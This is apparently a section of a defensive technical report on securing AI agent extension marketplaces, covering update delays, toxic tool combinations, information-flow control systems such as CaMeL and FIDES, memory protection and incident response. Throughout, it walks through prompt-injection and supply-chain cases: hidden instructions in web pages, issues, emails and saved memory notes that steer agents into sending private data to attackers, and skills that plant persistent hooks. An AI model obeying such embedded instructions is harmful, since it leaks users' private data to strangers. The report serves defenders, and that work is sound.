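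### Waiting before an update

Some companies let new versions age for a few days before installing them, in the hope that someone else will discover any attack first. The cases in earlier sections suggest how long they would need to wait:

| Attack | From harmful release to warning or removal | Would a 7-day wait have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
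| Cyberhaven | Less than 24 hours | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | At most 8 days | Perhaps |
| Paperclip look-alikes | 22 days | No |
| xz Utils | 33 days | No |
| event-stream | 52 days | No |
| ShadyPanda | Well over a year | No |

A one-day wait would have been enough in the first three cases, and a week would have covered at most one more. Waiting 30 days would have covered five of the eight. These are well-known attacks, not a random sample, but they suggest that an operator gets most of the benefit on the first day and then has to wait several weeks for much more.

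For the Paperclip skills, a seven-day wait after the harmful change on 11 July would have ended on 18 July, two weeks before Zenity discovered the attack. It would still have cut the exposure from 22 days to 15, but only if it applied to new installations as well as updates. Otherwise, someone installing them for the first time on 12 July would have received the harmful version immediately.

The table also assumes that someone would have noticed each attack just as quickly if everyone had waited. That is doubtful for LiteLLM, because 13 users reported the problem to PyPI, but more plausible for the Paperclip skills, which Zenity found by running them in its own test system. A wait mostly postpones the harm if nobody examines the update in the meantime, so a marketplace should give scanners and outside researchers each new version at once while ordinary users wait.

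Waiting does not protect against a trigger set for 2027, or against changes to linked pages or remote servers, which take effect immediately.

The main drawback of a delay is that users also wait for security fixes. Sequoia Capital reports that AIR's founders built an automated system that exploited one newly published vulnerability in 21 minutes, while a typical company takes about six days to install a fix. Sequoia is promoting a company it invested in, and one demonstration does not show how fast attackers usually work, but a further week's delay could clearly be dangerous once a flaw is public. A delay may do little harm before then. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in Claude Code 93 days before AIR published the flaw, so a company that installed the fix a week late was still protected almost three months before publication.

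A fixed wait can also prolong an attack that has already succeeded. Cyberhaven published a clean version of its extension a day later, and customers who already had the malicious version needed that update immediately.

The marketplace therefore needs a way to release urgent fixes early, but labelling an update urgent should not be enough to qualify. Jia Tan released the second xz backdoor under the pretence of fixing errors caused by the first. A reviewer should compare the urgent version with the approved one and confirm that it fixes a real problem before shortening the wait.

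How long to wait depends on the extension. A self-contained skill for formatting meeting minutes rarely needs an urgent fix, so its users lose little by waiting 30 days. An MCP server that accepts connections from the internet may need an urgent fix at any time, so one or two days is a better default, with a reviewer reading the comparison before the wait ends.

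## Judging tools in combination and across sessions

Pinning and update checks help users run the version that somebody reviewed. They do not protect users when every tool does what it claims and the harm comes from using several together. None of the five marketplace attacks depended on such a combination, so most of the evidence here comes from researchers' demonstrations and benchmarks, not from attacks on users.

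### How private data leaves through honest tools

An agent might have a mail reader, a web reader and a message sender. The user asks for a summary of a web page about meeting rooms. The attacker who wrote the page has hidden an instruction in it to find an invoice in the user's mail and send it to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it opens a page, searches the mail and sends a message. The user might have asked for any of these on another day, so no single call looks wrong. The attacker has not published an extension, and a marketplace could have reviewed all three tools perfectly without preventing the theft.

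In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The combination is dangerous because a language model receives the user's request and untrusted content, such as a web page, as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user. Willison thinks people who mix tools from different sources can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination.

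One extension can supply all three ingredients, as Invariant Labs demonstrated with GitHub's own MCP server. A stranger could leave an instruction in an issue on a public repository, and an agent that read the issue could then copy data from the owner's private repositories into the public one. Each tool in such a sequence may be working as its developer intended. Snyk, which owns Invariant Labs, calls the sequence a toxic flow in *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*.

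Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub bring in third-party content, as do 9% of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Many have a good reason to. For example, a skill that summarises a forum must read what strangers write there.

### Labelling three tools

To find dangerous combinations, an operator can label each tool with the ingredients it supplies.

| Tool | Opens private data | Brings in strangers' text | Can send data out |
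|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Yes | Yes, because anyone can email the user | No |
| Web reader | No | Yes | Yes, in the address of the page it requests |
| Message sender | No | No | Yes |

The mail reader and the web reader together already have all three ingredients. Giving each tool only one label would wrongly suggest that the tools are dangerous only when all three are present. If an operator removed the message sender, data could still leave through the web reader.

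The next step is to list where data can go.

| Flow | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Web page → agent → user | Allowed |
| Mail → agent → user | Allowed |
| Web page → agent → message to a colleague | Allowed, although the page may be wrong |
| Mail → agent → message to someone who may read that mail | Allowed |
| Mail → agent → message or web request to anybody else | Forbidden |

Toxic flow analysis automates this exercise. Invariant Labs (2025) describes software that graphs the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data are and whether it can send data out, then scores the sequences that could cause a leak. The software can work from a list of installed tools, records of agents in use, or both. Invariant Labs offers it as part of its own scanner and gives no figures for missed flows or false alarms. The consultancy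 Thoughtworks considers toxic flow analysis a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but its *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) rates the technique only "Assess", meaning worth exploring.

Such software finds what could happen regardless of anyone's intent, so it will warn about almost any agent with email and a browser. The warnings are most useful to a company, which knows what its employees have installed and can change it. A marketplace usually doesn't know what else a user has installed, but it can publish each extension's labels in machine-readable form. Clearing extensions one at a time is no substitute for checking them together. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 213 test cases in which individually cleared skills did harm in combination.

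### Removing a tool, asking for approval or blocking the data

There are three main ways to stop the forbidden flow.

| Remedy | Does it stop the flow? | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | Yes, if no other way out remains | Every task that needs the tool |
| Require approval | Only if the user notices the problem | Time, and attention for later requests |
| Block labelled data | Yes, if the labels and rules are right | Some legitimate messages |

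Removing a tool is the simplest remedy to check. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to give up. His *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026 and limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't keep malicious instructions out of what ChatGPT reads, so an answer may still be wrong. A company could instead use two agents, one with access only to mail and the other only to the web. Neither could complete the forbidden flow unless the user copied text between them.

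Approval depends on people reading what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected the command about 17% of the time when it came early in the session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

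Auto mode, which replaces most of these requests with an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the human approvals added almost nothing. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode. Even so, the gap is too large for an operator to treat a stream of approval requests as a strong defence.

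Automated checks can also fail. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model. On 27 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time.

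The agent can refuse to send the invoice because the stranger isn't allowed to read data with that label, so no human or model has to recognise an attack.

### How labels travel in CaMeL and FIDES

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as programs use the data, and checks them before a sensitive action. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES applied it to AI agents.

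Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL separates planning from reading. For example, a user might ask an agent to send the minutes to the address in Ben's last email.

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: fetch the email, find the address, send the minutes.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
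3. The software running the program labels the address as coming from an email.
4. Before sending, it applies a rule that recipients must be trusted. If the address is unfamiliar, it asks the user.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. It could still make the second model return the wrong address, so the fourth step is essential. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 without labels, which left it open to this attack, as the CaMeL paper pointed out.

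The labels themselves are easiest to see in FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. An integrity label records whether data are trusted or could have come from an attacker. A confidentiality label lists who may read them. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the meeting notes, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the budget, the readers of a summary of both are

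{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

FIDES can then enforce two rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a password, only if everything that led to the action is trusted. It may send data only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. The second rule limits the damage a malicious web page can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from obeying the page. The agent might still send the stranger a message, but without the invoice.

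Applied naively, the first rule would make an agent nearly useless, because one untrusted web page in its context would make every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name, such as "email 1", which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the planning model needs information from the email, a second model without tools can answer a narrow question, such as whether the email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain a hidden instruction, although an attacker may still influence which answer the second model gives.

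### What the labels cannot guarantee

FIDES guarantees only that private data don't travel directly to the wrong place, so they can still leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent invites a colleague to lunch only if the user's mail mentions a resignation. The invitation contains nothing private, but anyone who knows the rule can learn about the resignation from it. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, the noninterference described earlier, but it would essentially ban public actions after any tool that might have read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a similar gap in CaMeL, which adds no label when a program skips a step, even if skipping it reveals something.

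A more serious limit for marketplaces is that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools behave as described. Neither would have detected the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added, because the package added it after receiving the agent's request, and the visible recipient could have passed every rule. Information-flow control protects trustworthy tools from malicious data, so marketplaces still have to find the malicious tools.

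Skills are hard to classify as trusted or untrusted because their instructions come from a third party, but the agent is supposed to follow them. If a security team labels them trusted, a malicious skill can direct the agent freely. If it labels them untrusted, the agent can't take any consequential action because of them, which would defeat the purpose of many skills. A sensible compromise would be to trust each skill's instructions only for the tools that its listing declares. Tidy Minutes could then direct the agent to use its name lookup but not the user's bank.

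### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some with malicious instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded when there was no protection, and none succeeded when FIDES enforced its rules.

That result depends partly on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance which types of data attacks will use, and could easily trust the wrong one.

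The cost in completed tasks was high. These are the percentages with no attack under way:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Labels and rules only | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Average completion across the four columns fell from about 84% to 50% with FIDES, and to 42% with labels and rules but without the hidden text. A stronger model, o1, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, compared with 41% for the weaker model.

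Some of the loss is unavoidable even with better models, because in many of the banking tasks the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payments even when the file is genuine, because an attacker could have written it.

Researchers promoting rival systems have reported a similar trade-off for CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them (84%), the agent had made at most two tool calls before stopping. *MetaPermit* used a single model, MiniMax-M2.7, which did not reliably write programs that CaMeL could run, so the failures reflect that model's limits as much as those of labels. Even so, an attack success rate of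 zero means little without a task completion rate, because an agent that does nothing would also score zero.

Benchmarks may also overstate how well defences work. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that change as the agent works. Most kept task completion above 50% on AgentDojo, but completion dropped sharply on the new tasks. Meta SecAlign, which remained the most useful, let through 9.0% of attacks on the new tasks, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. A security team should therefore test a defence on a sample of its own work before adopting it.

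### Newer designs from 2026

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests exaggerated how much labels hinder agents. Those tests required protected agents to finish without help, but let unprotected agents act as though a person had approved everything. Several of the researchers worked on FIDES, so they had an interest in this argument, but it seems right. It would be fairer to count the tasks each agent can finish without asking anyone.

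The PRUDENTIA system tells the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. With o3-mini and no human approval, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the successful tasks (19.2 versus 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% versus 75.7%).

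PRUDENTIA avoids some approvals by asking the user to vouch for data instead of individual actions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of each action. This is convenient, and one careful decision may be better than ten hasty ones. But a user who vouches for a malicious email has approved everything in it, so the request should show who sent the email and what the agent will be able to do if the user approves it.

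CaMeL checks each action when the agent reaches it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. An operator can write a rule such as

AG(send_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every step of every possible path". The software turns the plan into a map of its possible paths and looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the planning model, which can try again. Rules can also cover order, such as requiring confirmation before an action, which makes this approach well suited to staged attacks. However, it simplifies loops and may therefore reject safe plans. It also leaves checks that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, to CaMeL.

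Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write out every branch in advance, without seeing the screen. This kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models. The plan fixes which actions are possible, but misleading content can still affect which branch the agent takes. Rules are also hard to write, because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

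Given these drawbacks, strict information-flow control is probably best used first for narrow, repetitive work. An agent that sends meeting minutes to a fixed list of colleagues needs few exceptions, while a general assistant that reads anything and writes to anyone will need many. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing methods can be too slow for agents that must respond quickly.

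### Memory as a source and as a hiding place

Memory can supply private data for a current attack and can also preserve an instruction for a later one.

In July 2026, Willison reported a case that shows the first risk. Claude can remember details from a user's earlier conversations, and Anthropic had restricted which web addresses it could open to make it harder for a malicious page to extract them. The researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in the restrictions and got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer to a website. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem, and it closed the gap by stopping Claude from following links inside pages it had fetched. Operators who label tools should therefore label memory as private data too, because an agent with no access to mail or files may still have a great deal of information about its user in memory.

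The second risk appears in the Tidy Minutes example, where a note saved on Monday changes a letter on Thursday. The best real example so far, which uses configuration instead of memory, is the ClawHub skill that added a hook to Claude Code's settings so that every later session ran the attacker's code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn about skills that load memory or instruction files from untrusted repositories.

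A harmful step can also happen later, outside the agent. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send messages to the user's inbox without approval, and opening one could leak links to the user's files. A log of the agent's session would have recorded only a message to its own user, because the data left when the message was opened. Messages to the user should therefore count as a way to send data out if they can load images or other content from outside addresses.

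### Four ways to protect memory

FIDES's formal model already includes stored data. When a tool saves something, the saved copy gets a label that combines the labels of everything that led to it. A note based on an untrusted web page would therefore still be untrusted on Thursday. To keep that protection across sessions, an agent has to save the label with the note. For the note about ducks, the record might look like this:

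| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Note | The team likes ducks |
| Written | 7 December 2026, during a request for minutes |
| Sources | The user's meeting notes; a house-style page on an outside site |
| Extensions in use | Tidy Minutes |
| Integrity | Untrusted, because of the outside page |
| Available to | Sessions that use Tidy Minutes |
| Expires | 6 January 2027 |

Recording the sources is the most important of the four defences, because the other three depend on it. If the house-style page turns out to be malicious, the security team can also use the record to find every note that drew on that page. The software that runs the agent must write the record, rather than the model, because an attacker could instruct the model to describe the note as the user's own preference.

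Reviewing each write to memory is the second defence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists memory updates alongside tool calls as actions that untrusted data should not control. An agent could save trusted notes automatically and hold untrusted ones for review. If it asked about each note as it arose, users would probably click through by reflex, as they do with other approval requests. A weekly list might work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is only suggestive, since some of those plans were presumably unhelpful, but people do seem to read a plan before accepting it.

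An expiry date limits how long a harmful note can be triggered. Suppose only a certain kind of request triggers the note, and the user has a 2% chance of making one on any given day. Over a year, the note is almost certain to be triggered. If it expires after 30 days, the chance is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If it expires after 7 days, the chance is about 13%. Short expiry dates would annoy users because their agents would keep forgetting their preferences, so it makes sense to apply them only to untrusted notes. A copy or summary should also keep the earliest expiry date among its sources. Otherwise, an agent that summarizes its notes every week could preserve a harmful one indefinitely.

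The last defence is to separate memory by extension. If only sessions that use Tidy Minutes can read its notes, the duck never reaches Thursday's letter, and uninstalling the plugin can delete the notes as well. This is straightforward for an MCP server that keeps its own records, but harder for a skill, because the agent writes the note and may have several skills in its context. The cautious solution is to attribute the note to all of them. Users would lose some convenience, since a preference learned while writing minutes would no longer carry over to letters unless they chose to share it.

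### Settings that outlast the decision behind them

Configuration files need stricter protection than notes because the agent's software acts on them automatically. They can contain hooks, standing instructions, permissions and lists of MCP servers.

Permissions are a particular problem because users create the dangerous ones themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing everything. If someone adds such a rule to finish one task, a malicious skill can use it days later to run its own commands without asking. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again if the user leaves auto mode.

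An approval can also become unsafe when the thing it covers changes owners. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that Salesforce's list of trusted sites still included a domain whose registration had expired. They registered the domain and showed that Salesforce's agent could send customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and introduced a system for managing trusted addresses. Like admission verdicts, permissions should therefore have expiry dates, and any routine check for lapsed domains should include approved addresses.

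Agents should not be able to change their own hooks or permissions during ordinary work. A company can keep the files that define them in a place that the agent can read but not edit, and have an administrator make any changes. If an extension needs a new hook, it can request one through the update process, where a reviewer will see it.

A marketplace can test whether an extension leaves anything behind before admitting it. The tester saves a copy of a clean machine's settings and agent memory, installs the extension, uses it for several tasks and uninstalls it. The tester then compares the machine with the saved copy and starts a new session to see whether the agent behaves differently. After a test of Tidy Minutes, only the minutes should remain.

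## Watching installed extensions and removing them

Some harmful behaviour first appears on a user's machine, weeks after an extension has passed every earlier check. Marketplaces can rarely see those machines, so the companies whose employees use the agents do most of the monitoring. A marketplace can still keep testing the extensions it has published, warn users and, in some cases, switch off installed copies.

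### What to record

A company needs an inventory of every extension on every machine, with the hash of each version and the dates it was in use. Old entries matter as much as current ones. If an employee used postmark-mcp 1.0.16 for a week and then uninstalled it, a list of current extensions would omit it, but the publisher would still have a week of that employee's email.

The company also needs a log of tool calls that records the time, session, extension, files opened and network addresses contacted for each call. Tracing a call back to its MCP server is easy because each tool belongs to one server. With skills, the agent itself issues the commands, so the log should list every skill in the agent's context at the time.

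Logs can't help a company investigate an attack if it deletes them before anyone discovers the attack. The harmful Paperclip guide was available for 22 days, so a company that kept logs for 14 days would have lost the first eight. ShadyPanda's harmful updates lasted well over a year. But detailed logs contain private text, so keeping them for years is also risky. A reasonable compromise is to keep full logs for 30 days and a brief record of times, versions, file names and addresses for two years.

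| Signal | What it may reveal | How early | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed files no longer match the approved hash | An unreviewed version | Before the new files run, if the agent checks at startup | The user edited the skill |
| A new network destination | Remote content, or exfiltration | At the first connection, which may already carry stolen data | The developer changed hosting companies |
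| A tool call unrelated to the user's request | A trigger that has just been met, or a harmful note in memory | During the harmful act | The task needed an extra step |
| A new hook, scheduled task or permission | A payload meant for later sessions | Often before the payload runs | An updater or a daily reminder |
| New behaviour in a repeated detonation | A changed page or server, or a date that has arrived | One test interval after the change, at best | The model approached the task differently |

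### Comparing connections with the documentation

Unit 42, whose parent company sells monitoring software, recommends comparing an extension's connections with its documentation. This comparison is also useful after installation. Unit 42 gives no figures for how well it works, but the marketplace attacks give a rough idea.

Comparing an extension's connections with its documentation should have exposed ClawHavoc on Macs, because the page named in the documentation led to a second, undocumented server. It would have missed postmark-mcp, which sent hidden copies of emails through Postmark's own service along with the originals. It could also have missed the Paperclip look-alikes, because the attacker's setup guide gave the address of the harmful download. The company should therefore compare connections with a list saved when it approved the extension, rather than with the current documentation.

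This comparison works best for extensions that contact few addresses. Tidy Minutes contacts one name-lookup server, so any second address is worth investigating. A web reader visits new addresses all day, so a security team would learn almost nothing from the comparison.

Companies should record connections at their network gateway, where an extension cannot interfere with the log. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) reports that ShadyPanda's code switched to harmless behaviour if someone opened the browser's developer tools. According to Zenity Labs, the altered Paperclip software tried to fetch its payload only once in each project folder and deleted the downloaded file after a minute. An alert that waits for repeated contact would never have gone off. A disk scan the next day might have found little, so a single entry in the network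 log could be the best evidence left.

### Testing again after admission

A marketplace should repeat detonation whenever an extension changes, and also on a schedule, because it cannot see every change. PolicyLayer, a vendor that catalogues MCP servers, says it checks npm for new versions every ten minutes and contacts remote servers every hour. It runs a new scan when the set of tools changes. The hourly check doesn't log in, so it may miss tools that a server shows only to its customers.

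ClawDocs' *Skill Verification*, part of an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, reports that in February 2026 ClawHub began rescanning active skills daily. Rescanning an unchanged file can detect malware that researchers have identified since the last scan.

The system that Truong-Le and colleagues tested took up to about 7.6 minutes to detonate each skill. At that rate, detonating 30,000 skills again would occupy one system for about 158 days, and doing so every month would require six systems. If only the 12.5% of skills that AIR counted as relying on changeable outside instructions needed frequent tests, three systems could test them all every week.

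Testers can also set the clock in the test environment 30 days ahead. A payload that starts on a fixed date and continues, like those in the NuGet packages, might then appear in testing a month before it affected users. The test would still miss a payload that acts on only one day, unless the clock was set to that day.

### Five events that look harmless alone

Suppose a company's logs contain these events:

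| Date | Session | Event | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | A | Tidy Minutes opens the house-style page, which is longer than it was in August | Somebody revised the style guide |
| 7 September | A | The agent saves a note with an email address for the minutes archive | Users like agents to remember such things |
| 21 September | B | The user uninstalls Tidy Minutes | The user found a better tool |
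| 5 October | C | The agent opens the notes of a board meeting | The user asked for minutes |
| 5 October | C | The mail tool sends the minutes to the directors and the archive | Companies archive their minutes |

The archive address belongs to a stranger, and nobody at the company ever typed it. It came from the house-style page.

A log that covered only Tidy Minutes would end on 21 September, two weeks before the theft, and one that covered only session C would show a user asking for minutes and an agent sending them. A company that deleted its logs after 14 days would have lost the page and the note by the time it needed them.

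The record of each note's sources, described in the previous section, can link these events if the software also logs which notes each session loads. When the mail tool is about to email an address for the first time, the software can search backwards for where that address first appeared. Here it would find the note, and then the page. The company can hold the message if the search runs before the email is sent, but not if an analyst runs it the next morning, after the minutes have been sent.

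Innocent activity can leave the same trail. An agent might read an address on a supplier's website, save it and send an order there a month later. The order is meant for the supplier, unlike the private board minutes, so the software should hold only messages that contain private data and ask the user about them.

### Responding to a harmful extension

Once a security team has confirmed that an extension is harmful, it should take these steps roughly in order:

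1. **Disable it.** Disabling is better than uninstalling at first, because uninstalling can destroy evidence. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* describes separate commands for the two. It also tells users to reload plugins after a change, so a session that is already open needs attention. The team should also block the attacker's addresses and cancel any account access that a remote server has.

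2. **Preserve evidence.** The team should copy the extension's files, the agent's settings and memory, the logs and any linked pages. It should do this before contacting the publisher. When Koi approached postmark-mcp's publisher, the publisher deleted the package, but Koi told Infosecurity Magazine that it had already saved what it needed.

3. **Establish which versions ran.** The inventory shows who had a harmful version, and the logs may show whether its trigger was met. Zenity advises treating the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran. If someone only installed the extension, the team should investigate further. Zenity suggests searching network logs for the attacker's addresses and matching the results with traces on each machine.

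4. **Rotate credentials.** This means issuing new passwords and keys and cancelling the old ones. It should happen on a clean machine, or the attacker may collect the replacements too. Zenity recommends rotating every credential within the program's reach unless the team can rule out that it ran. With postmark-mcp, this included any credentials that had passed through email. Publishing tokens are especially urgent because an attacker can use them to infect other people.

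5. **Clean memory and configuration.** ClawDocs advises checking the agent's memory file and scheduled tasks. Hooks, permissions and lists of MCP servers need the same check. If the team has no clean copy to compare them with, rebuilding the machine may be safer.

6. **Notify users.** The notice should give the affected versions and dates, what the extension could reach, and what to do. It should also go to people who have since updated or uninstalled.

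7. **Publish an advisory.** Other companies and marketplaces can then search for the same extension.

A marketplace should send its first notice well before the sixth step, because users have to carry out most of the other steps themselves. It can send a fuller notice when it knows more. OpenClaw has a similar rule for publicly disclosing failures of ClawHub itself when users need to act, for example by rotating credentials.

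### Why delisting is not removal

Installed copies of postmark-mcp kept sending emails to the publisher after the package disappeared from npm. The Paperclip takedown also left installed copies in place. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to remove the skills by hand, and Zenity warns that copied instructions may survive in other repositories and catalogues.

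Even uninstalling an extension may not end an attack. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that posed as automatic updaters and created a scheduled task on the user's machine. The task kept contacting the attacker's server after the user had removed the skill. Delisting the skill would have left both it and the task in place.

Browser users who installed a malicious extension can also remain at risk after stores remove it. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* gave this warning about extensions that Google, Mozilla and Microsoft had removed. None of these sources measures how many copies stayed active.

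### Which marketplaces can disable installed copies

Editor and browser stores have much stronger powers over installed copies than most agent marketplaces. These were the documented powers in late 2026:

| Marketplace | What it can do to an installed extension |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace | Uninstall a malicious extension automatically |
| Chrome Web Store | Disable malware automatically; warn the user about other removed extensions |
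| Firefox add-ons | Block an add-on, or disable it and let the user turn it back on |
| Claude Code marketplaces | Drop a removed plugin from the user's settings at the next start and show a notice |
| ClawHub | Refuse new installations and updates of a blocked version |
| MCP Registry | Mark a server as deleted, so that other catalogues can drop it |

In response to the event-stream attack, Microsoft scanned every extension in its marketplace for the malicious code and automatically uninstalled those that contained it, according to its *Event-Stream Package Security Update* (2018). It announced this on 26 November, the day npm removed flatmap-stream. The developers of the affected extensions had done nothing wrong, so a search limited to suspicious publishers would have missed them. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* describes the current version of this system, a block list that VS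 Code enforces.

Claude Code's removal notice is a newer and weaker tool. According to Anthropic, a marketplace owner can mark a plugin as removed in the catalogue, and versions from 2.1.193 onward act on this. The user's copy of the catalogue has to be current, but automatic updates are off by default for third-party marketplaces, so someone who never refreshes it could keep using the plugin. Users also learn from the notice only that the plugin has left the marketplace, which gives them no reason to rotate credentials.

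Administrators can block a whole marketplace in Claude Code. Anthropic says this prevents installations and updates, so administrators should check separately for plugins that are already installed. Removing the marketplace from Claude Code uninstalls every plugin that came from it, including harmless ones.

ClawHub depends more on its users. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes holding, hiding and revoking listings, but no power to disable installed skills. ClawDocs' *ClawHub* says that skills never update on their own, so a user who doesn't try to update may never see the refusal. A company can partly fix this by checking its skills every day with the verification command in OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*. The command looks up ClawHub's stored scan of the installed version and reports a failure if the verdict has become malicious. It doesn't start a new scan, so its result is only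 as recent as the stored one.

The power to disable or hide extensions can hurt honest developers. In August 2026, Google removed GoFullPage, a screenshot tool with more than 11 million users, from the Chrome Web Store, and some users found it disabled and marked unsafe. Android Authority (2026) reports that GoFullPage's developer blamed a copyright issue, not a security problem, and that Google was working with the developer to restore it. ClawHub once hid skills automatically after enough users reported them. According to ClawDocs, ClawHub dropped the rule after a security advisory showed that four ordinary accounts could hide any skill, including official ones.

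User reports should start an investigation, not disable an extension by themselves. Mozilla distinguishes between restricting an add-on, which the user can reverse, and blocking it. Agent marketplaces could likewise use reversible restrictions for policy disputes and blocks for confirmed malware. Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page* describes a useful protection for developers, in which Chrome shows no warning while a developer still has time to fix or appeal a possible violation. An operator should not extend that grace period to an extension that is stealing passwords.

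### Sharing advisories between marketplaces

The Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database lets organisations check for malicious packages that others have found. Its entry for postmark-mcp lists the registry, the package and the first malicious version, 1.0.16, in a machine-readable format. A company with an inventory of its installed extensions could have automatically checked every machine against that entry within minutes.

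The entry does not list the address that received the stolen emails, so a marketplace could use the entry to find the same package but not a different extension that sent data to the same address. OSV's July 2026 entry on the fake Browser Use package was more useful for this because it included the attacker's domain.

Advisories about agent extensions need more detail than a package name and version. Many skills have no version number, so an advisory should identify the repository and commit and give a hash of each harmful file. It should also list the addresses involved and anything the extension leaves behind. A remote MCP server has no package to hash, so its advisory should give the start and end dates of its malicious behavior. If the start date is unknown, the date of the last clean test is the safest one to use.

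Other catalogues also have to act on the information. When the Model Context Protocol registry removes a server, it marks the server "deleted" but usually leaves the description readable. Other catalogues can request every entry that has changed since a given time, and the project advises them to keep each status current. But a server can be marked "deleted" for spam, malware or illegal content. Someone who installed a spam server can delete it, while someone who installed malware may need to replace every password, so a separate field for the reason would help.

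Direct contact between operators can be faster than waiting for a public entry. After the first GlassWorm attack, the Eclipse Foundation said it was sharing intelligence with other marketplaces, including Microsoft's. An operator could share an attacker's domain this way on the day of discovery and publish the full advisory later.

### Which times to measure and publish

An operator should publish three separate durations for each incident: from the harmful change to its detection, from the first report to removal, and from removal to user notice. For the Paperclip skills, detection took 21 days. Removal took less than 12 hours after Zenity's report, which was only about 2% of the time the harmful guide was available. The time to user notice is unknown.

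The date of the change is often the hardest fact to establish. A repository's history usually shows it, but a linked page may have no history. If the marketplace checks the page every week, it can place the change within a seven-day range, and it should publish that range instead of picking the date that makes it look better.

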